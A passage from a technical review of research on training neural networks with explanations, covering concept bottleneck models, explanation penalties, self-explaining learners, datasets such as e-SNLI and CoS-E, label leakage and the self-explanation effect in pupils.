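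Their evidence on learning speed is more relevant here. The contextual networks reached low training error in fewer passes over the data. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained on random subsets, from 1% to 20% of MNIST and from 2% to 40% of the reviews, the contextual networks needed far fewer examples to get close to their best accuracy. A simple explanation is that a moderately sized dictionary limits the system's flexibility, since the whole system is a linear model with one entry and as flexible as a deep network with many. Such a limit helps when the training set is small, whether or not the linear models make sense as explanations.

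The design can also fail in a way that leaves accuracy untouched. If the context alone reveals the label, the deep network can learn to output one linear model whenever the answer is yes and another whenever it is no. The choice of model then gives away the answer and the attributes contribute nothing. Al-Shedivat and colleagues counter this with a term that rewards uncertainty about the label given only the chosen linear model. They also prove a guarantee. If the system's error is at most ε and this remaining uncertainty is at least δ bits, then using the attributes raises the probability of a correct answer by at least

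(δ − 1) / log₂|Y| − ε

where |Y| is the number of classes. With ten classes, δ = 3 and ε = 0.02, the attributes account for at least 58 percentage points of accuracy. With two classes δ can't exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no task like the one in Uganda.

A test with noise gives more direct evidence that these networks use their explanations. As Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise to the attributes, the contextual networks became less accurate. LIME, the post-hoc method, still produced linear explanations that matched an ordinary network's decisions almost perfectly, even when the attributes were nearly pure noise. In a study of hospital patients' survival, reading the built-in explanations also revealed a variable that directly recorded death in hospital, which the researchers then removed. This was a gain for generalization, though it came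 from people acting on an explanation rather than from the training objective.

### Concepts supplied by experts

Unlike both of these designs, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) restricts the network's explanations to concepts chosen by people. Each training example comes with a label y and a list of concepts c, and the network must predict the concepts from the input and then the label from its predicted concepts alone. This is explain-then-predict with a fixed vocabulary. For knee x-rays, the label is a grade of arthritis and there are ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For photographs of 200 bird species, there are 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

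Koh and colleagues trained the two halves in three ways. In "independent" training, the halves learn separately, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In "sequential" training, the first half is trained first, and the label predictor then learns from the concepts it predicts. In "joint" training, both halves learn together on a weighted sum of the two losses. Koh and colleagues also trained a "multitask" network that predicts the concepts as an auxiliary objective but doesn't have to use them to predict the label.

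| Network | Error on knee grades (root mean square) | Error on bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The multitask row is the most relevant to the joint loss from the beginning of this report. Training on concepts as a side task lowered the error on both datasets by more than the variation between training runs. The studies of e-SNLI-style text explanations that Hase and Bansal reviewed found no such gain. The network may have been able to use concept labels because they are more uniform than sentences and the same concept recurs across thousands of images.

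Making the network predict the label from the concepts alone improved results on the knee x-rays but worsened them on the bird images. The knee result fits the condition behind the theorems, since radiologists assess these same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts are steps in the process that produces the label. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it, but there was no comparable saving in data on the bird images.

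Koh and colleagues sketch a theory of the saving for the simplest case, in which every relationship is linear. With d input dimensions, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the labels, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

once there are many training examples. Take ten concepts and a thousand input dimensions. If the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the labels, the bottleneck has at most about a tenth of the standard model's avoidable error. If they are equally noisy, the ratio is about a half. Concepts are useful here because they are few and clean.

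Koh and colleagues also ran one of this literature's few tests of out-of-distribution generalization. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, and at test time they reshuffled the pairings, so a robin might move from the sky to a grassy plain. The standard network got 62.7% of test images wrong, while the joint and independent bottlenecks got 48.2% wrong. The bottlenecks did better because many species share a concept such as a black wing and appear against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to whether a wing is black even when it is a perfect guide to the species. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help, however. Their comparison also leaves out the multitask network, so it doesn't show whether learning the concepts is enough or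 whether the network has to predict the label from them.

A bottleneck also lets a person correct the explanation and see the answer change. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per x-ray with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint network trained with very little weight on the concepts, the same kind of correction made the grades slightly worse, so the network's "bone spur" value no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by a bone spur. The concepts that SENN learns on its own also have little to do with the experts' concepts, since recovering the ten clinical concepts was no easier from a SENN than from a standard network.

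Two papers from 2026 also test corrections. *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark paper, compares architectures under a fixed rule that lets a user correct up to a set number of wrongly predicted concepts, for example by deleting "dots" from the description of unmarked skin. *Caption Bottleneck Models* uses a caption as the bottleneck, so a text classifier labels an image from its caption alone. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the classes that the classifier most often got wrong. But the added concept was the top-ranked one for the image's *correct* class, so it was in effect a hint about the answer, much as the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label.

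### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Concepts tell a network what to look for. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, instead tells it what to leave alone. His explanation is the input gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each input value. A pixel with a large gradient is one that would alter the prediction if it changed. For each training example n, an annotator marks the input values d that should be irrelevant by setting A_nd to 1, and the loss becomes

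L = L_label + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The middle term is zero when the output doesn't react to the marked values and grows when it does. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters. In Hase and Bansal's scheme this is an explanation used as a prior.

Ross tested the penalty on a modified version of MNIST. Each training image had a small square in one corner, in a shade of grey that depended on the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test images. The same network scored 96% on normal MNIST. When he marked the squares as irrelevant, the penalty restored test accuracy to that level. In a second experiment, he added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that the flower measurements predicted the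 diagnosis. Without the penalty, accuracy dropped from 92% to 81% when he removed the flower data at test time. The penalty eliminated nearly all of this drop.

A third dataset shows how much the content of the annotation matters. Each image is a 5 by 5 grid of coloured pixels, and either of two rules identifies the class: the four corners match, or the three middle pixels in the top row all differ. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When Ross penalized the corners, it switched to the other rule, and 50 annotated examples were enough if every training step included some of them. When he penalized everything *except* the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. This resembles a small version of the parity puzzle with the relevant positions marked. But correct annotations about what to ignore can also slow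 learning. Penalizing only the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets, because it ruled out the easier rule and left the network to find the harder one.

This method requires someone to know the shortcut beforehand. Ross suggests a partial solution, which is to train a network, mark the inputs it relied on most, train another that is penalized for using those inputs, and repeat. On the doctored digits, the second network already recovered normal accuracy with no human annotation. An expert would still have to judge which of the resulting networks based its predictions on the best reasons. The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is also hard to choose, because held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores well. Ross advises raising λ₁ until the label term and the explanation term are about equally large.

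### Random reasons that work just as well

Ross notes that marking *every* input as irrelevant can also improve generalization, by making the network less sensitive. Some of the benefit of "right reasons" may therefore come from reduced sensitivity rather than from the reasons themselves. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about an image.

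Networks for this task often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a network can usually answer them correctly without using the picture. Networks that do this score worse on the VQA-CP benchmark, because its test questions have a different mix of answers from its training questions. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten points, apparently by making networks look at the right part of the image. HINT trains the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people looked at, and SCR penalizes it when a correct answer depends more on unimportant regions than on important ones.

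Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods after replacing the human importance scores. In one version they inverted the scores, so that the network learned to rely on the irrelevant regions. In others they used random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The baseline network, trained without importance scores, answered 40.1% of test questions correctly.

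| Image regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between rows are no larger than chance would produce, and the versions trained on good and bad advice got mostly the same questions right. In all the versions, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss term disrupted the network's memory of which answers usually go with which questions. On the related benchmark VQAv2, where the mix of answers stays the same from training to testing and that memory is useful, the methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to about 61%, even with human cues.

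They then dropped the cues and added a term that pushes the network's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9%.

Networks trained on the human cues relied on a relevant region more often than the others did, though still for only about 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. So the explanations improved slightly, but this improvement did not contribute to the networks' accuracy.

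This objection doesn't apply to all of Ross's results. In his coloured grids, the choice of which pixels to penalize determined which of two rules the network learned, an effect a general regularizer could not produce. Ross's annotation covers the shortcut exactly, so the penalty discourages the network from using it. In visual question answering, the shortcut is in the wording of the question, which cues about image regions don't address, so any accuracy they add is more likely to come from side effects. Similar controls with scrambled text rationales have since become standard in work on language models.

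### Learning by Self-Explaining

*Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) introduces LSX, a system in which a network improves its own explanations without human annotations. The idea comes from studies of students who explain material to themselves. Training has four stages and involves a *learner*, which does the task, and a *critic*, which judges the learner's explanations by trying to do the same task from them.

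1. **Fit.** The learner trains on the task in the usual way, for example by classifying digits.
2. **Explain.** It produces an explanation for each of a set of examples. In the simplest version this is a map showing how much each pixel mattered.
3. **Reflect.** The critic receives the explanations and tries to classify the images behind them. Its error is the measure of how bad the explanations are.
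4. **Revise.** The learner trains further on a weighted sum of its own classification loss and the loss on its explanations.

The last three stages can be repeated, and only the learner is needed after training. In the pixel-map version, the learner receives the gradient of the critic's loss. A second version produces logical statements, such as "this is a bluebird because it has a blue wing and is small". The critic ranks several candidate statements for each class by how well they fit the images, and the learner is trained to match the highest-ranked one.

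Stammer and colleagues compared each LSX learner with an identical one trained for the same number of steps without the critic. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, first for the ordinary learner and then for LSX.

| Task (version of LSX) | Smallest training set | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (pixel maps) | 89.8 → 91.6% | 93.8 → 94.3% | 98.7 → 98.0% |
| Chest x-rays (pixel maps) | 58.7 → 61.2% | 58.5 → 61.8% | 60.9 → 63.4% |
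| Scenes of geometric objects (logic) | 91.4 → 94.5% | 96.8 → 97.3% | 99.0 → 99.1% |
| Ten bird species (logic) | 83.6 → 84.5% | 87.1 → 93.1% | 93.1 → 96.3% |

The average gain from LSX was 2.1 points on the small training sets, 2.6 on the medium ones and 1.3 on the full ones. LSX did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the exception was MNIST with all 60,000 training images. With even less data, the benefit shrank or disappeared. The gain was only 0.3 points with 300 digits, and with 30 bird photographs LSX did about two points worse than ordinary training, though results varied widely between runs. A learner that has learned very little gives poor explanations, and training on even the best of them can reinforce a mistake.

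LSX also reduced reliance on planted shortcuts. On Ross's digits with grey squares, it raised accuracy on clean test images from 63.5% to 79.0%, even though neither the learner nor the critic had seen any clean images. A map that highlights only a corner square probably gives the critic less information than one that traces the strokes of the digit. When the critic did have some clean images, LSX did only slightly better (88.4%) than a learner that simply added those images to its training data (86.9%). On the scenes of geometric objects, LSX raised accuracy by four to five percentage points in both conditions.

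With a different shortcut, LSX lowered accuracy instead of raising it. In another modified version of MNIST, every digit has a characteristic colour in training and a random colour in the test. A pixel map highlights the digit's pixels whether the network is using their colour or their shape, so the critic can't distinguish a good reason from a bad one. An explanation can steer a network away from a shortcut only if that type of explanation can show the shortcut. When all the training data contained the shortcut, LSX lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 57.6%. When the critic's examples didn't contain the shortcut, accuracy fell from 87.2% with ordinary training on the same data to 46.0% with LSX.

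Stammer and colleagues describe LSX as regularization through explanations, but they also tested whether the content of the feedback matters by replacing the critic with one that guesses at random. On 3,000 digits, accuracy was 94.3% with the real critic, 93.8% with none and 93.1% with the random one. On 150 bird photographs, the real critic raised accuracy by nearly six points, while the random critic left it roughly unchanged. Unlike HINT and SCR, LSX seems to depend on the content of the feedback.

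It is less clear what that content is. After LSX training, a simple linear classifier could tell the class of a chest x-ray from its pixel map 99.9% of the time, up from 74.9%, although the learner labelled only 63.4% of test images correctly. The learner may have begun to produce a recognizable pattern for each class, which would score well with the critic without describing the evidence in the image. Contextual explanation networks can fail in much the same way. However, Stammer and colleagues found that blanking out the pixels that the maps marked as important reduced the learner's performance more after LSX than before, and blanking out the rest reduced it less. By that measure, the maps had become more faithful to what the learner was using.

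The one experiment with language used a pretrained model that handles images and text. The model answered questions about pictures and then completed the phrase "because …" several times, and a separate language model picked the best completion for it to train on. Accuracy was 80.7% before any further training, 85.1% after training on answers alone and 85.7% after training with the explanations as well. This was a single run, so the small difference between the last two results is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

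### Predicting one's own activations

Every method so far relies on an explanation that a person could at least try to read. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave that up. Their networks classify an input and also predict their own activations, the numbers that pass through one of their inner layers. If a is the list of n activations and â is the network's prediction of them, the loss is

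L = w_c·L_label + (w_s / n)·‖â − a‖²

Unlike a human-written rationale, this target is true of the network by definition, though it means nothing to a reader.

Both the prediction â and its target a depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected that making the activations easier to predict would simplify the network. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews using two measures of complexity, the spread of the parameters in the final layer and the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Both fell in nearly every setting, and the threshold generally fell further the more weight they gave to self-prediction.

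These networks mostly didn't generalize better, though simpler networks are supposed to. Accuracy stayed level or dipped slightly on the two image tasks and rose a little on the film reviews. When self-prediction was weighted heavily, the smallest MNIST networks stopped learning the digits properly. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) looks for a different benefit and suggests that learning to predict their own attention helps agents predict the attention of other agents.

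It is unclear whether the simplification has anything to do with self-knowledge. One reader, commenting on the team's own account of the work, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, pointed out that a network could always guess zero and then shrink its activations until the guess was nearly right. If an activation is 4, the squared error of that guess is 16, and shrinking the activation to 1 reduces the error to 1 without any self-modeling. A standard penalty on large activations would have the same effect. The team replied that their loss depends on how activations vary together as well as on their size. They agreed that a direct comparison was a good idea but had not yet run one. Another reader suggested that the extra task only used up spare capacity, since even the smallest networks were larger than the digits required. That would explain why the same task did damage when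 its share became too large.

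## Benchmark studies with explanations written by people

Training a network to explain itself in sentences requires example explanations, and before language models could write them, researchers paid people to. These datasets let researchers train the same network with and without explanations on tasks of realistic size. Most of these comparisons found no gain in accuracy. A few found large gains, but several of those studies also added a second language model, which could have produced the gain by itself.

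### How workers wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, marked the words that mattered for the label, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of the marked words. For a contradiction, workers had to mark words in both sentences. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, which contains the unsupported claim. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

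Software rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied one of the sentences. Many workers still used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair and explains nothing. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for close matches and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment pairs, partly because the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

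### Equal accuracy and mediocre explanations

Camburu and colleagues trained each design five times and averaged the label accuracy. They then graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

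Attention lets the generator look back at individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it writes.

The first two rows differ by 0.05 points, while accuracy varied by about 0.25 points from one training run to the next, so learning to explain had no measurable effect on accuracy. Explain-then-predict lowered accuracy by more than two points. Almost all of that loss came from writing the explanation, since a classifier that read explanations written by people got 96.83% of labels right.

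The explain-then-predict networks wrote better explanations, but this doesn't show that explaining first improves explanations. Camburu and colleagues selected the predict-then-explain network for its label accuracy and the others for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. The 34.68% also covers only the 80 pairs that the predict-then-explain network labeled correctly.

Many correct labels were based on incorrect explanations. In one example, the premise described firefighters leaving a subway station, and the hypothesis described them putting out a fire inside it. One network wrote that firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which "doesn't imply" that they are putting out a fire. The first half is nonsense, but "doesn't imply" is enough for the second network to choose the correct label, "neutral". Computing the label from the explanation therefore does not guarantee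 sound reasoning.

### Better representations, slightly

Training with explanations might have taught the network more about sentences in general, even though accuracy on SNLI was the same. To check, Camburu and colleagues kept each trained sentence encoder fixed and trained small classifiers on top of it for ten other tasks, such as judging film reviews and rating how similar two sentences are. The encoder trained with explanations did significantly better than the label-only encoder on four tasks and significantly worse on one. The differences were small. On opinion polarity, for example, accuracy was 88.46% with labels only and 88.78% with explanations.

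Any extra text-generation task might have had this effect, so they also trained an autoencoder as a control, which had to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation. It did significantly worse than the label-only network on six tasks and better on two. The effect therefore depends on what the network has to write. But the control is imperfect, because reproducing a sentence rewards the encoder for storing exact wording, which may itself hurt performance. Training on explanations shuffled between sentence pairs would have been a closer comparison.

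The gains disappeared when the network had to label pairs from other inference datasets without further training. Accuracy was 53.27% without explanations and 53.54% with them on SICK-E, and 57% and 57.16% on MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The explanations transferred even less well. Among the first 100 MultiNLI pairs, only 1.92% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right, and most of the rest were nonsense or off topic.

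### WT5 and the ceiling on e-SNLI

The 2018 networks wrote poor explanations, so perhaps they could not learn enough from the human ones. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) removed that possible limitation by starting from T5, a language model already trained on a large collection of web text. They trained it further to write a label followed by an explanation when the input began with the word "explain", and only the label otherwise. For a film review, the target with an explanation might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

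The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, against 91.6% for the best earlier model. Human raters accepted 90% of its explanations but only 78% of those in the dataset. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that explanations help, because the two models differ. The closest comparison is on MultiRC, a reading test whose explanations are passages marked in the text. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 87.6 on it without explanations and 86.6 with them.

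Narang and colleagues also kept every label but removed explanations from the training data until only 100 were left. Label accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant. If the half-million explanations had been improving accuracy, removing nearly all of them should have lowered it.

Scores on this test set had little room to improve, however. Human annotators agree with the accepted SNLI label about 89% of the time, so a model that scores 92% matches it more often than a typical annotator does. Some of the remaining errors probably come from disputable labels, which no explanation could help a model predict.

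### Commonsense questions

The best-known positive result comes from CommonsenseQA, whose questions were much harder for the models of the time. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* introduced CoS-E, a collection of explanations written by workers who knew the right answer, such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

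The researchers trained GPT, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, to write an explanation from the question and the answer choices, without being given the right answer. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, then received the question and GPT's explanation and picked an answer. On 950 held-out questions, BERT alone got 63.8% right, and the combined system got 72.6%.

BERT did use the explanations. When the researchers rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. Only about 9% of GPT's explanations contained the choice that BERT then made, so GPT was not simply passing its answer to BERT. But the baseline has one pretrained model and the full system has two, so the extra nine points could reflect what GPT had learned from its own pretraining text. Giving BERT text from a GPT that had never seen a human explanation would have been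 a useful control, but the study did not do this.

Another experiment used only BERT, which received the human explanations during training but no explanations at test time. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, or about 16 more correct answers out of 950, which could be due to chance.

The main result reversed on a harder version of the benchmark, which had five choices per question. BERT alone scored 56.7%, BERT combined with GPT's explanations scored 55.7%, and BERT trained on human explanations scored 58.2%. In many of the combined system's mistakes, GPT's explanation contained the correct answer, but BERT did not pick it. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place, and BERT chose something else. Using the same explanation generator on two other benchmarks lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on SWAG and 0.3 points on Story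 Cloze.

The quality of the human explanations may also have limited the gains. When Narang and colleagues asked raters whether the CoS-E explanations supported the answers, the raters accepted only 16%. For a question about what Little Sarah thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Using a better language model raised accuracy far more than explanations had. Narang and colleagues cite a score of 83.7% for ALBERT, a stronger successor to BERT, without explanations, while their own largest model scored 82.7% with them.

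### Label leakage

BERT answered 89.8% of the 950 questions correctly when it had human explanations at test time as well as in training. It still scored 84.5% when the researchers removed the question and left only the explanation and the choices. These high scores mostly reflect label leakage, since 58% of the CoS-E explanations contain the right answer. The human explanations in e-SNLI have the same problem.

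Leakage can also do harm when it occurs only in training. A network given each example's own explanation can learn to infer the label from it and neglect the rest of the input. That explanation is missing at test time, so this strategy no longer works. Hase and Bansal raise this objection to an earlier method that retrieved explanations at test time but gave the network each example's own explanation during training.

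Human explanations can help at test time even when they don't name the answer. BERT scored 67.6% when given only CoS-E explanations that shared no word with any of the answer choices, compared with its baseline of 63.8%. An explanation can hint at the answer without naming it, so this gain is an upper limit on what the reasoning itself contributes.

### Ten medical exam questions

Li, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, avoided leakage by keeping explanations out of the classifier's input. Their system, PEGNET, trains a classifier and a text generator that share no parameters. The generator learns to write the human explanation and to produce probabilities for the possible answers. An extra loss term penalizes differences between these probabilities and the classifier's. Explanations can affect the classifier only through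 this term, which is a form of distillation.

PEGNET scored 92.5% on e-SNLI and 80.8% on the five-choice version of CoS-E. Its English classifier was ALBERT, but Li and colleagues give no result for ALBERT alone on either dataset. Narang and colleagues cite a figure of 83.7% on CoS-E, which suggests that ALBERT may do at least as well there without the generator, though the two figures come from different teams and may not be exactly comparable.

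The informative test used Chinese medical exam questions, with 2,172 for training and 242 for testing. Medical experts wrote the explanations, which average nearly 60 words. Removing the loss term that connects the two networks lowered accuracy from 62.81% to 58.68%, a difference of ten questions. The generator also learns from the correct answers, so the classifier may have gained from imitating the generator's predictions, regardless of what the explanations contained. Li and colleagues report that the improvements from joint training were not statistically significant.

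On this exam, retrieved passages and extra labelled questions improved accuracy more than explanations did. Passages from medical books and databases had already raised the classifier's accuracy from 28.92% to 58.68%. Adding 17,629 questions that had answers but no explanations raised it to 69.01%. The full system with the same extra questions scored 70.66%, which is only four more correct answers. Questions with answers alone are also much cheaper to collect than explanations.

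### A task that needs explaining

Hase and Bansal asked when an explanation could help, and built an artificial task where one should help. Each input is a list of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The first two entries determine which numbers to count. If a list starts with 962 and 1, the label is 1 when the list contains more 80s than 40s. If it starts with 962 and 2, the numbers to compare are 17 and 27. The explanation for either list is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

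There were 500 such codes and only ten training lists for each. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, got less than 65% of test labels right without explanations. Hase and Bansal then gave it explanations as inputs, but only those of other training examples, so that the label could not leak. A second network converted every list and explanation into a vector and chose the explanations closest to the new list. Accuracy rose above 95%. Without explanations, ten times as much training data raised it only to 87%.

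The advantage disappeared when there were only a few codes, and therefore hundreds of lists for each, because RoBERTa could learn the counting rules from the labels alone. The advantage also depended on finding the right explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed the code from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, close to chance.

In one experiment, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations could keep a network from relying on a shortcut. In the training data, whenever a list had more 80s than 40s, it also had more 17s than 27s. The network couldn't tell from the labels alone which pair mattered, but an explanation could identify it. Hase and Bansal supplied explanations that named only the relevant pair, then tested the network on lists where the two pairs agreed half the time. It scored about 75%, the score expected if it couldn't tell which pair to count. A person would take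 the two numbers in the explanation as an instruction, but to the network they were just two more numbers in the input. It had to learn from examples how to interpret explanations, and it couldn't do so when both pairs agreed in every example.

On real data, retrieval had no measurable effect. The table shows test accuracy for models trained on the full training sets. SemEval and TACRED test whether a model can name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, such as a person and their spouse.

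| Dataset | Human explanations | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| SemEval | 203 | 76.94% | 76.91% |
| TACRED | 169 | 88.29% | 88.59% |

Smaller training sets gave the same result, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

Hase and Bansal derive six preconditions from the artificial task. The most general is that the explanation must help the model infer something useful that it can't infer as well from the input alone. The others concern retrieval. Explanations must be relevant to examples other than their own, and some easily computed feature, like the code 962, must link them to those examples. The classifier must be able to learn what the explanations mean. The classifier and the retriever must each be reasonably good before the other starts to learn from it. At least one of these preconditions presumably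 fails on the real datasets, but the experiments don't show which. The sentence about the stick may well fail the relevance condition, since few other pairs depend on whether somebody's hands are full.

### Problems larger than any in training

All of these accuracy figures, apart from the few transfer tests, come from test examples that resemble the training data. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (Li, Fang and colleagues, December 2024) tested models on larger problems and found very different results, which shows how much the choice of test can matter. It doesn't test human explanations, though, because its explanations are records of an algorithm's steps, generated by a program and reworded by GPT-4o.

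Each problem is a set of numbered arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and the model has to decide which to accept. It starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The rest stay undecided. For example, if nothing attacks argument 6, the model accepts it. If 6 attacks 2, it rejects 2. If 2 was the only attacker of 1, it accepts 1.

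Li and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, on 60,000 problems with 6 to 25 arguments. One version of each model learned to write out the steps and then the answer, and another learned to write only the answer. On new problems of the same sizes, the models that wrote out the steps did only slightly better. On problems with 26 to 35 arguments, the accuracy of the answer-only models fell sharply, in some cases to about 30%. The table gives average accuracy on these larger problems and includes models trained on steps without their reasons.

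| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68% | 58% |
| Result of each step, then the answer | 72% | 66% |
| Reason and result of each step, then the answer | 85% | 80% |

For example, one result is "reject 2", and the reason is that 6 attacks 2 and the model has accepted 6. Most of the gain came from including the reasons. The versions with reasons also contain more text, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the logic from the effect of the extra length.

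These models also write their steps at test time, which gives them more computation and a place to record intermediate results. The gain may therefore not come from better internal representations. The study is closer to the theorems on chains of thought than to e-SNLI, because its explanations are the procedure that produces the answer.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models had already learned. A language model trained on billions of words has probably learned that a person holding a stick is not empty-handed, so the crowdworker's explanation adds little. It can't have learned that 962 stands for 80s and 40s, so an explanation of that helps a lot. Simulated agents that start without such background knowledge can also gain from explanations. But prior knowledge doesn't explain why the networks of 2018, which had learned far less than T5, also gained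 nothing on SNLI. They gave correct explanations for only about a third of the labels they got right, so they may have learned too little from the explanations.

A saturated test set can hide a real benefit, as may have happened with WT5 on e-SNLI. Saturation is less likely to account for the TACRED result, because Hase and Bansal raised accuracy there by a statistically significant 1.28 points when they doubled the training data from 5,000 to 10,000 sentences. But TACRED had only 169 explanations, so it was not a strong test of their value.

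The choice of test examples matters most for the question of generalization. Networks can score well on ordinary test sets by using shortcuts, so the null results on those sets leave open whether explanations help on different kinds of data. The small transfer gains in e-SNLI suggest that explanations don't help much there, at least for the networks of 2018.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger transfer test. They trained T5 and a newer model, OLMo, to write labels with explanations, then tested them on 19 other datasets covering inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries. An OLMo model trained on e-SNLI scored 0.86 on e-SNLI itself and 0.54 on data from other sources, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each label equally. Training on explanations therefore does not guarantee that a model will generalize. Models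 with better explanations also tended to predict labels more accurately, but this correlation partly comes from the scoring method, which compares each explanation with the correct label and so gives a lower score to a model that justifies a wrong one.

They mainly compare different sources and amounts of explanation data, which doesn't isolate the effect of explaining. But they cite a 2022 study by Alexis Ross and colleagues, which found that training on explanations made models rely less on misleading cues when the training set was small. That would fit the artificial counting task, where explanations helped most when each rule had few examples. A more direct test than any ordinary benchmark score would be to train the same models on small sets of labels, with and without human explanations, and test both versions on the 19 datasets.

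## Controlled experiments with people and simulated agents

Much of the hope that explaining will help neural networks comes from research on people. Psychologists have found that learners who explain new material to themselves often understand it better, a finding called the self-explanation effect. In some of their experiments, and in similar ones with simulated agents, the researchers invent the task, so they know which rule is correct and which easier rule learners might adopt instead.

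### Pupils who explain what they read

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to read a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system and explain each sentence aloud. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked what a part of the system was for. Ten other pupils read the passage twice without prompts. After reading that the septum divides the heart into two sides, a pupil in the first group added that it is like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which the passage left out. Chi and colleagues counted only such additions, not paraphrases, as self-explanations.

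Scores rose from pretest to posttest by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other. On the hardest questions, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Nobody told the pupils whether their explanations were right, so the extra learning presumably came from combining the text with what they already knew. But the prompted pupils spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others, so some of the gain may reflect longer study.

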